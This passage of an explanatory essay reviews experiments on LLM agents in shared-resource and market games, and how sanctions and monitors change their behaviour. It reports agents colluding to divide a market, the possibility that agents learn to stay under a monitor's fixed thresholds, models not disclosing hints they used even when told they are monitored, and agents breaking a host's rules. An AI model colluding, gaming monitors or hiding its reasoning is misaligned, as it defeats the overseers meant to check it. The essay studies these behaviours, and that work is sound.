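*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding a punishment stage slightly reduced the agents' contributions, but in Ostrom's experiments fines reduced overuse even when people couldn't talk. The agents also showed almost no sign of retaliating in the round after someone punished them. That spares a group from feuds, but it also suggests that the agents weren't adjusting much to what had just happened to them.

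### An outside monitor compared with written rules

If a group's members won't punish one another, a monitor can do it instead. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor in a simulated market where two companies, each run by an agent, sell the same two products. Each agent tries to maximise profit by choosing how much of each product to make. If each company concentrates on a different product, both can charge customers more.

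The study compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. In one, the agents had no rule against dividing the market. In another, their prompts included a fixed text prohibiting it. In the third, a program monitored the companies' output and applied penalties. The program first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200. It could also suspend a company from the market for several rounds.

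| | No rule | Written rule only | Monitor with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The monitor lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with having no rule, a large effect, and by 1.21 compared with the written rule alone. The score fell in all six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written rule had mixed effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both companies used Grok, but with GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

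The threat of penalties did not stop most companies from breaking the rule at first. The monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, but only 12 suspensions. The agents apparently changed their behaviour largely in response to penalties they had already received.

However, the fines may not be the only cause of the improvement. In every round, the monitor also sent the agents a notice with their current status and advice on how to return to good standing, while agents with the written rule saw only the same fixed text. Testing a fourth group with notices but no fines would show the effect of the feedback alone.

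The monitor also tracked some of the measures of market concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score collusion. A company could therefore improve its score by learning to stay below the monitor's thresholds while still restricting output in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. The lower profits aren't conclusive evidence that collusion fell, because fines account for part of the drop.

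### What a penalty is for a language model

In most of these games, a fine appears as a number in the agent's next prompt. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) includes the prompt for one such game. The prompt lists everyone's past contributions and punishments, then asks the model to think about the incentives and make a decision. The model doesn't change between rounds, so if the software left the punishments out of the list, the agent couldn't know that anyone had punished it, except perhaps from a lower score.

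The agent also needs a reason to want more points or profit. The companies in the market study had one because they were instructed to make a profit. An agent whose instructions mentioned neither might not change its behavior after reading about a fine.

Suspension and removal take effect however the agent reacts. When the monitor in the market study suspended a company, the simulation set the company's output to zero regardless of the agent's decision. Agents that Rehm's groups expelled could no longer fish.

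### Telling agents that someone is watching

None of these experiments tested the effect of observation by itself. GovSim announces every catch, and the monitored agents in the market study also faced fines.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested the effect of telling models they were being monitored, but on a different kind of behaviour. The researchers gave models questions containing hints and checked whether the models mentioned the hints when explaining their answers. Models did so 20.7% of the time normally and 21.8% of the time when told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The models had not overlooked the hints, since they confirmed seeing them in 99.4% of the normal trials when asked afterwards.

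A model loses little by admitting that it used a hint, so this result doesn't show whether an agent would give up fish or profit because someone was watching. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules even though they expected an automated check, but an agent might react differently if a person were watching.

The design used in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) could separate these possibilities. Some agents are told that university researchers are observing them, others that an automated auditor is observing them with no humans involved, and others that nobody is observing them. Researchers could give the same messages to agents in the fishing task and compare the groups' catches.

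Researchers would also need a group of agents that are told nothing about observers. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) distinguishes a model with no information about observers from a person who has been told something about observation and may doubt it. An agent that reads "nobody is watching" might likewise suspect a test. If it then behaved well, researchers could wrongly conclude that observation made no difference.

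### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that simulated penalties can work even though they are only text, because their method requires only that agents respond to incentives. The agents don't need to care about rules or have anything like feelings. The argument is a good one for agents instructed to maximise profit. Real agents also learn of many sanctions through text, such as an error message from a website.

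But a deployed agent usually has a task rather than a score. If the travel guide fined the tour company €100, the fine would probably never reach the agent that edits the opening hours, though it could lead the company to change the agent's instructions. A message saying that the account can't edit until a person replies would reach the agent directly and interfere with its task, so it is closer to the penalties in these experiments.

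Another worry is that models may recognise the games from textbooks. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o1-mini referred to a Nash equilibrium, a situation where no player gains by changing strategy alone, in about 36% of its explanations for its contributions, compared with about 4% for the more cooperative models. o1-mini may have been giving the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing.

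The researchers checked for this by retelling the game as a story about a community project. Llama contributed as much as before, and o1-mini still contributed less, so they consider the basic pattern robust. But the share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding fell from 69% to 46% in their single run, so the wording mattered quite a lot for that model. The story also kept all the numbers of the original game. A stronger test would hide the dilemma in ordinary work, for example by having research agents share a database that slows down when they send too many queries.

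The hardest objection to these experiments to answer is that the prompt largely determines what the agent does. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, Rehm showed agents a law that would remove one of them. With no added advice, they voted for their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Rehm concludes that the agents have almost no stable disposition.

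Piatti and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with instructions that favoured neither cooperation nor greed, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left out any suggested goal. Neutral instructions make models easier to compare, but operators have no reason to use them. A company that wants 40 entries updated by morning may say so forcefully. Anyone who tests whether an agent obeys a host's rules should therefore repeat the test with impatient and self-interested instructions, because an agent that obeys the rules under neutral instructions might not obey them under these.

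*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses such games, including one with a shared pool and sanctions, to predict how well teams of agents do scientific work. A predictive link would make the games more useful to companies that build such teams. It would be less informative about agents in a shared environment, because members of a team work towards the same result, while the tour company's agent and the guide's volunteers may have different goals.

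The most practical result for hosts comes from the market study, in which a rule worked much better when backed by a monitor and penalties than as text alone. But the monitor could see everything both companies produced and always knew which company was responsible. Few hosts can do either, so the same penalties would probably deter less. Researchers could measure how quickly the effect fades by hiding a random share of each company's output from the monitor, or by letting a fined company return under a new name.
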